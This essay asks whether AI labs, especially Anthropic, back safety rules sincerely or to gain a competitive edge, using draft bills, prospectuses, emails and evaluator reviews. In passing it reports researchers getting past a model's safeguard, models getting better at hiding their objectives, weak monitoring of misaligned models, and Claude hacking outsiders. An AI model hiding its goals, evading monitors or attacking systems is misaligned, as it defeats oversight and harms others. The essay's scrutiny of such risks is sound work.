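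Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The security engineer Provos (2026) soon made the most detailed version of that argument in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and system cards. Provos argues that legally requiring all of these before a model's release would turn an ordinary expense into a barrier against competitors. The thresholds spare small labs, but a well-funded challenger comes under the law at about the time it becomes a competitive threat. The spending test could even catch a lab with no revenue yet.

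Suppose compliance costs $30 million a year, and a startup's revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million. At a 40% margin, the extra sales bring in $8 million, so crossing the threshold leaves the startup $22 million worse off. Its revenue would have to reach $565 million for it to earn as much as before. A company that doubles its revenue every year would get there in about two and a half months, and one that grows by 10% a year would need about 18 months.

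A lab that spends $1 billion a year and sells nothing could afford the $30 million, but delay would hurt it more. If the evaluation held up its first product for two months, the lab would spend about another $170 million with no income. Anthropic, by contrast, can keep selling its older models while it waits.

So Provos is right that the burden would fall more heavily on a challenger than on Anthropic, as most fixed costs do. But the law could remove much of this disadvantage without losing the safety benefit. It could give companies a grace period after they cross the threshold, and it could pay evaluators from a common fund to which each lab contributes in proportion to its revenue. Anthropic's plan mentions pooled funding as an option. If Anthropic insisted on proportional contributions, it would pay far more than its challengers, which would be good evidence that it isn't using the rule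 against them.

The usual reply to Provos is that the plan exempts small firms and binds Anthropic itself. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the rules it supports could slow its growth "relative to competitors", but this is weak evidence because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus. Competitors' prices are better evidence. Provos notes that Fable 5 costs $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, costs $1.40 and $4.40. He concedes that the current thresholds may exempt GLM and its Chinese rival Kimi. In that case, the law would raise Anthropic's costs but not those of its cheapest competitors.

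Anthropic wrote that training a dangerous model may become cheaper, and that a threshold based on a model's abilities might then make sense. Provos expects such a threshold to reach open models. Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, the government would have to restrict who may host or sell the models in the United States, while foreigners and criminals kept using them. Anthropic didn't say whether the revenue and spending tests, which exempt small developers, would remain. Without them, the law would cover far more of Anthropic's competitors.

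There is a good safety argument for dropping the exemptions for small firms, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company builds it. Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Exempting small firms protects competition but sacrifices some safety, so critics can't fairly fault Anthropic both for exempting them and for considering whether to cover them. It would be fair to fault Anthropic if it covered them without any evidence that their models are dangerous.

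Provos would rather protect the places where attacks do damage, by making computer systems survive unpatched flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Anthropic's plan includes DNA screening, but Provos points out that it only sketches such measures, while its release rules come with thresholds and fines. This is a fair criticism of the plan's balance but a less convincing reason to have no release rules, because better defenses take years to install.

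Anthropic's position on open models lends some support to Provos's view. In July 2026 Nvidia organized a letter against limits on open-weight models. Masnick wrote on the blog Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic never signed. Anthropic says it doesn't want a ban, but it publishes no open models, so limits on them wouldn't restrict its own models.

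### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two days after Amodei asked for a power to block dangerous models, the Trump administration issued the export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Provos, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed one of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to describe several known minor flaws and demonstrate one exploit.

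Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two of Anthropic's regular critics, also disliked the order. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes them calling it "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" even for people who disagree with Anthropic's strategy. They expected labs to delay new models if the government could act at any time without explaining why.

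The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic was sincere. The state power it had asked for was used against its own products, but Anthropic didn't choose this loss and probably didn't expect it, so the loss shows little about what the company was willing to give up. The episode doesn't show hypocrisy either, because Anthropic had asked for decisions based on outside evaluations, with safeguards against arbitrary use, and the order had neither.

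The order is evidence against the idea that Anthropic had captured its regulator, or could rely on new powers being used only against others. After June, a lab that wanted rules only to hurt its rivals had a strong reason to stop asking for them. Anthropic continued to support mandatory testing and a federal power to block models. But it also had a new reason to make that power hard to use, and its next proposal did so.

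### The draft bill that leaked in October

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft is therefore unusually useful for comparing what a lab asks for in public and in private. The details of the draft below come from that article and from Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

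| Question | Public framework, June | Private draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the evaluators? | Government standards, and perhaps licenses and ratings | Evaluators register and can certify themselves |
| When may the government block a model? | After a missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
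| Who decides? | Several options, including an agency or a court | A federal court, without deferring to the government or the evaluators |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides them only narrowly, and only with a very strong federal law | Congress overrides the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and states can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Can the rules change? | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may update its guidance | The Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

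Where the framework offered lawmakers a choice, the draft mostly took the option that was easier on developers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving it available might harm anyone. Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including in the draft's rules on security and on automated AI research.

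Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, responded within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints his statement and answers it point by point. Cimino said the draft turned the framework into legal language and left out ideas that were too new. He promised to narrow the section on state laws. He defended court review as protection against abuse, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. This defense is reasonable, since CSIS found similar thresholds in all the American bills it compared.

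Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because he thought circulating the draft at all showed Anthropic could live with a weak law, since lawmakers treat a company's draft as its request. He objected most to the rules on blocking. Cimino had compared them to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, but Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo, so the government must be able to block first and argue later. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by a lab might be the government's only source of information from inside that lab.

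A hypothetical example supports Mowshowitz here. Suppose blocking a model for two weeks costs $1 billion, and leaving it available has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so blocking is worthwhile. But a judge might well decide that a 2% chance is not an imminent risk, and under the draft the judge would have to consider the $1 billion cost but could ignore the $2 billion in expected damage.

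In his December post, as translated by 凤凰网科技, Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and that its section on state laws was too broad. He had not read it, because he saw it as a quick contribution and not a serious push to pass a law. He also argued that courts can make regulation stricter, because an agency that can block models at will may get careless and approve too much, while one that has to convince a judge must do rigorous work. Even if that is true, it justifies going to court but doesn't explain why the court should weigh the harm on only one side.

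He also wrote that Anthropic's private advocacy has always matched its public proposals, but by his own account the draft differed from them on state laws. Part of that difference was already public. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state lobbying, had said in the summer that only the federal government should be able to block a model, though he called it an evolving conversation.

Honest drafting errors should sometimes make a bill stricter than its author intended. Nearly all the errors that critics found favored developers, which suggests that Anthropic's interests influenced the text. However, the critics were looking for weaknesses and would not have complained about a clause that was too strict. Hashim and Mowshowitz both saw a company protecting itself, and Hashim connected this to the way the government had targeted Anthropic. Self-protection seems the most likely explanation.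 That motive is self-interested but has little to do with holding off rivals, because a weaker power to block models would protect OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic.

In the same post Amodei promised to support five things:

- internal risk assessments,
- mandatory tests and audits,
- outside evaluators with the access of an employee,
- waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and
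- delays until a model meets safety conditions.

He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states may exceed. Anthropic's next draft, or its comments on someone else's bill, will show whether it also asks for these in private.

### A speed limit for everyone

The speed limit Amodei has in mind would extend Anthropic's own 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days and make it binding on every frontier lab. If a lab trains a new model every 120 days, a 60-day wait would leave its researchers working with the previous model half the time. The lab whose new models speed up research the most would lose the most. Anthropic has reported large gains of this kind, so it would bear a substantial share of the burden. But the rule might also suit a lab with fewer chips than its competitors, if it kept those competitors from using their extra computing power to pull ahead.

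OpenAI instead called for US-led international technical standards on September 21, nine days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also reportedly planning a standards body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, said these calls looked like a disguised anticompetitive scheme that would let dominant labs write the industry's rules. He competes with those labs, so he has a stake too. His worry is easy to test by checking whether smaller labs and open-source developers get votes in the new body and whether its standards require methods that only a large lab can afford.

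More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international system that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording and that Altman had talked to the White House about the need for pacing. The signers wrote that competition kept any lab from slowing down alone.

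Their problem has the same structure as a *cartel's*, where a group of competitors agree to limit what they sell. Suppose two labs each sell $20 billion a year of AI services, and building the next model costs $6 billion. If both build it, neither gains customers, and each is left with $14 billion. If neither builds it, each keeps $20 billion. If only one lab builds it, that lab takes $8 billion of sales from the other and has $22 billion, while the other has $12 billion. Each lab earns more by building the model whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither built it than if both did.

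In this example, an agreement to stop would raise each lab's profit by $6 billion and leave customers with an older model, even if there were no safety risk. The same agreement could also prevent a catastrophe. Whether the goal was profit or safety, the labs would need a way to check on each other and punish cheating.

Antitrust law makes it legally risky for AI labs to agree to pause together. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal among competitors to limit output without considering its justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a lab that pauses on its own runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact is the riskiest design. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with a common auditor, who would test models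 and order a pause when one failed. Even then, a failed test at one lab would halt work at another, which a court might see as a joint restriction. A plaintiff would use as evidence the same commitments and checks that make a pause effective.

The labs could not rely on safety as a defense either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market, but a lab's lawyers would not want to spend years in litigation to find out. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the legal problem would disappear if Congress ordered the pause.

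In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a narrower proposal, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let labs share information about threats such as distillation without breaking antitrust law. Its sponsors say price-fixing would remain illegal. Amodei has asked for a similar waiver for some safety conversations, but neither the bill nor his waiver would clearly cover a joint pause.

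Sharing threat information can also harm competition. A developer that Anthropic wrongly suspects of distillation can currently switch to OpenAI. If the labs exchanged lists of suspects, the same mistake could cut the developer off from all of them. The exemption would be safer if labs could share evidence of attacks but each had to decide for itself whom to refuse, and if developers on a list could appeal.

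A joint pause would look less like a cartel if a failed safety test triggered it and someone with no stake in the labs decided when it ended. It should stop only the dangerous work and leave each lab free to cut prices and improve its existing products. Newcomers should be able to keep working as long as their models pass the same tests.

Congress could also test the labs' motives by taxing the $6 billion that each lab saves, much as it taxed the profits from scarce CFCs, or by requiring the labs to spend it on safety research. Labs that wanted the pause for safety could still accept it on those terms, but a cartel would no longer have a reason to agree.

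## What labs' own records reveal about their reasons

Congress has not offered the labs a pause on those terms, so outsiders mostly have to judge motives from what the labs write and say. The cost of lying varies a lot between kinds of record:

| Record | What a false statement can cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Embarrassment | Almost any lab would cite safety, whatever its motive |
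| System card or technical report | Embarrassment, and since 2026 a fine in California | The lab decides what goes in |
| Filing to investors | Lawsuits from shareholders, who needn't prove an intent to deceive | Lawyers add every risk they can think of |
| Document that outsiders check | A published contradiction | The lab controls much of what the outsiders see and publish |
| Private papers that come out in court | Penalties for perjury or for hiding evidence | Each side picks the passages that help it |

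Private papers are the best evidence of a lab's reasons, mainly because people seldom expect outsiders to read what they write to colleagues. Press statements are the worst evidence because they can leave out commercial reasons. For example, Anthropic said it limited Claude Mythos Preview purely for safety, but its leaked draft announcement also mentioned how expensive the model was to run.

Labs are about as likely to cite safety when announcing a competitively motivated restriction as when announcing a safety-motivated one, so the announcement is weak evidence of motive. Private records can be much more informative. Suppose staff discuss the danger before any commercial question in 60% of the private email threads behind safety-motivated restrictions, but in only 15% of those behind competitive ones. Finding such a thread would raise the odds of a safety motive from even to 4 to 1.

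A statement that hurts the lab is more credible than the table suggests. A lab that admits to a commercial motive loses some of the trust that a safety reason would earn, and it has little to gain by inventing the admission.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI acknowledged a competitive motive in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was a less important reason than competition at the time, though he expected that to change. Interviews are normally weak evidence, but Sutskever had no obvious reason to exaggerate the commercial motive.

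The details OpenAI withheld also suggest that it was more concerned about competition than misuse. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has would not help anyone write a phishing email, but it would help another company build a similar model. OpenAI did have a safety reason to avoid helping competitors, because it feared that a race between labs would lower safety standards. It had asked forecasters how to launch GPT-4 without speeding up such a race, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would help. Withholding technical details served the same purpose, and unlike a delay, it cost OpenAI no sales.

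### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus's risk factors, the section that warns investors what could go wrong, run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The law punishes companies for leaving out an important risk but hardly ever for adding one, which probably explains much of that length. So Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is only weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

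The specific warnings are more informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as telling investors that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic added that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment because they have become better at hiding their objectives. A company that talked about danger only to make its product sound powerful probably wouldn't volunteer these warnings, although Anthropic's lawyers may have insisted on including them.

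Anthropic told investors much the same about regulation as it tells the public. In passages Lansing quotes, the company says it has advocated industry-wide standards so that AI's abilities don't advance faster than safety practices, and that these rules would apply to Anthropic too and could delay its models. This description fits both the strict framework Anthropic published in June and the weaker bill it was privately showing to Congress in October, so investors could not have learned from it which version the company would push for.

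The match is worse on competition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had cited AI building better AI as a main reason for the whole industry to slow down. A company can want everyone to slow down and still fear falling behind if nobody does, without contradicting itself. But the plan gives Anthropic a strong commercial reason to deny other developers help with AI research, which it did with Fable 5.

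Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had played down how much it would sacrifice for safety. He read it as willing to let in outside evaluators even if other labs didn't, but to slow down only if the industry did too. Five weeks later, it announced its six-week training delay without waiting for anyone else. If Anthropic talked about safety only to impress the public, we would expect it to do less for safety than it told investors. It apparently did more, although it waited until it had sold the shares.

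Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about risks to everyone else. That is a reasonable criticism of what the law requires companies to disclose, but a prospectus is written for people buying shares, so the omission is almost no evidence of motive.

### OpenAI's emails and Brockman's diary

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI responded that March by publishing old emails that revealed some of the founders' private reasoning. Sutskever sent one of them on January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI announced its founding.

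Discussing an article about the danger of a sudden jump in AI's abilities, Sutskever worried that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI got closer. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was right for the time being, because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

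Sutskever's email is good evidence that OpenAI didn't invent the safety reason for secrecy as an excuse in 2023. He gave that reason in private seven years before GPT-4, when OpenAI had no product to protect. The self-interested reason in the email, recruitment, was a reason to be open. But OpenAI had just publicly said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. So the founders were less committed to openness than they appeared, even though their private reason was respectable.

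Sutskever later said that competition was the bigger reason for the GPT-4 decision, so the email alone doesn't explain it. He may have believed in the danger all along, while OpenAI may have acted on it only once secrecy had also become profitable. OpenAI also picked these emails to defend itself. Musk's side used others, including one from May 2015 in which Sam Altman told Musk that if humanity was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman may have feared a careless developer, wanted to beat a rival, or both.

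In 2026, entries from the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became part of the record in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2017, while the founders were arguing about whether to set up a for-profit company, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had taken the entries out of context. The case went to trial in Oakland that spring. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether the founders had betrayed the charity.

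Brockman's diary is strong evidence that he thought about getting rich, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's restrictions. He was writing about money and control of the company, not about what to publish. Apple's internal messages were more useful because employees were discussing the wording of the restriction itself.

Sworn statements also deserve less weight when they help the person making them. Anthropic's executives told a court that the Pentagon's blacklisting could cost billions, and a high figure helped their case. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel upheld the supply chain designation in September. Neither court had to decide why Anthropic had its limits on military use.

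### Rules that make a lab name its reason

Outsiders would not need a lawsuit to learn why labs withhold something if labs had to give their reasons. California's SB 53 makes them do so for the safety documents it requires. A developer may redact only what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe in the published version what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

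The law is useful here because it treats trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds. A lab that wants to hide its computing budget from competitors can say so, which leaves it less need for a pretext. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A lab can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, but Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. The prospect of investigators reading the full text is probably a bigger deterrent than the fine.

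An outsider who has seen the full text can check whether a lab gave the right reasons for its redactions. The nonprofit evaluator METR did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four of its five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that "public safety" should have read "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one could have been published with little harm.

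Anthropic used the safety label for only one of the five redactions. A lab that habitually disguised commercial secrets as dangerous information would have used it more often, so this is evidence against pretext. But five redactions are a small sample, and Anthropic knew that METR would check them.

Anthropic's reason for a much larger set of redactions is harder to classify. In October METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR notes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Either a lab worried about careless competitors or one protecting its lead would give that reason. Anthropic had acknowledged both kinds of concern three weeks earlier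 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that some safety information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

The test for Fable 5's limit would also work here. Outsiders could ask whether Anthropic would show the redacted material to a competitor with equally good safeguards.

### What reviewers found in the private versions

Reviewers can also compare what a lab tells the public with what it knows. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* and gave METR a fuller version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Some examples that Anthropic left out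 of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

That omission made Anthropic look safer than it was. There may have been a good reason for it, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But the company could have kept the examples secret and still told readers that they pointed to weaker monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither. A company determined to hide the problem would probably have used that right.

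*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a second gap in the same report, between what Anthropic said publicly and privately about how much AI had sped up its research. Publicly, Anthropic said AI had sped up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was therefore accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean a speedup well short of double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

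An earlier mistake also favored Anthropic. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR considered the evidence in that report inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of evidence that appeared later. Not every error has favored Anthropic. The company privately told METR that flaws in one experiment had probably made Opus 4.6 look better at secretly completing suspicious tasks than it was, so the published result probably overstated the danger.

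Rules about redactions don't help when a lab leaves something out of a document from the start. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no marked redactions to judge, though it relied on a lot of evidence the public couldn't see. Amodei admitted the general problem in September, writing that even with hundreds of pages of reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

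Amodei's solution was to give evaluators employee-level access and let them publish without Anthropic's editorial control. In practice, Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR could still disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. This is better than leaving redactions undisclosed, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about the evidence they would most like to see.

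Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that labs' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. This would also let outsiders tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Gyges, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), doubts that METR is demanding enough, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies, it shares an office building with lab employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR's published criticisms suggest that it isn't just doing Anthropic favors. But an evaluator that accused a lab of using safety as a pretext might well lose its access, so the absence of such an accusation is weak evidence that the lab is sincere.

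METR has tried to treat the labs alike. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR said that none of the information redacted for any of them mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. An outside review can therefore protect most of a lab's secrets without hiding the basis for the review's findings.

### Transparency scores

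Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models' development, capabilities and use. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The average for all 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also changed the criteria.

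The kind of information a company withholds can reveal its motive, though a low score alone can't. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and computing power. A list of the books and websites in a training set would be very useful to a competitor or to a publisher suing over copyright, but of little use to someone planning an attack, so commercial and legal reasons explain this secrecy better than safety does. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose nearly all of this information and stay in business. But IBM doesn't build frontier models, so it has less to lose and its disclosures are less likely to help anyone build a dangerous model.

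### How honest records can mislead

A company can have several real reasons for a restriction, because the people who approve it can have different ones. Suppose five executives vote for a restriction, two because they fear misuse, two because they fear copying by competitors and one because the company is short of chips. Even if all five described their reasons truthfully in their emails, a lawyer could quote two of them to argue that the motive was safety, or another two to argue that it was competition.

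The public record of a company's decisions has the same weakness as the famous cases from other industries, because people choose which decisions to cite. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, including its heavy spending on automating AI research and its dropped promise to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answered with his own list of costly safety decisions, such as strict biology filters, the delay of Mythos and the refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He defended some items on Calvin's list and conceded that others were mistakes. Both men picked their examples from hundreds of decisions.

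People also write differently when they expect a lawsuit. After Brockman's diary appeared in court, executives at every lab had a reason to put fewer candid thoughts in writing, and a cynical company could fill its files with memos about safety. The most reliable documents date from before anyone expected a dispute, which is one reason Sutskever's 2016 email is stronger evidence than a similar email from 2026 would be.

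Even a candid memo can contain a self-serving mistake. One item on Calvin's list was a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were mainly due to "misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. Its staff may have sincerely believed it, but they probably examined it less critically than if it had come from OpenAI. An internal record can show that they believed it, but not that they had good reason to.

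A lab that discloses more also gives its critics more to quote, as Anthropic learned when its own system card revealed Fable 5's hidden limit. Its August report disclosed another failure. For eleven months, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and held around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web put the second figure in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also warned investors that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors".

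Counting damaging facts makes the most open lab look the worst. If one lab publishes 500 pages containing ten damaging facts and another publishes 50 pages containing three, the first has the higher total, but it has only two per 100 pages while the second has six. Even the rate per page favors a lab that leaves out its failures. A fairer comparison would put the same questions to every lab, such as whether its filters ever failed to run, and count a refusal to answer against the lab that refused.
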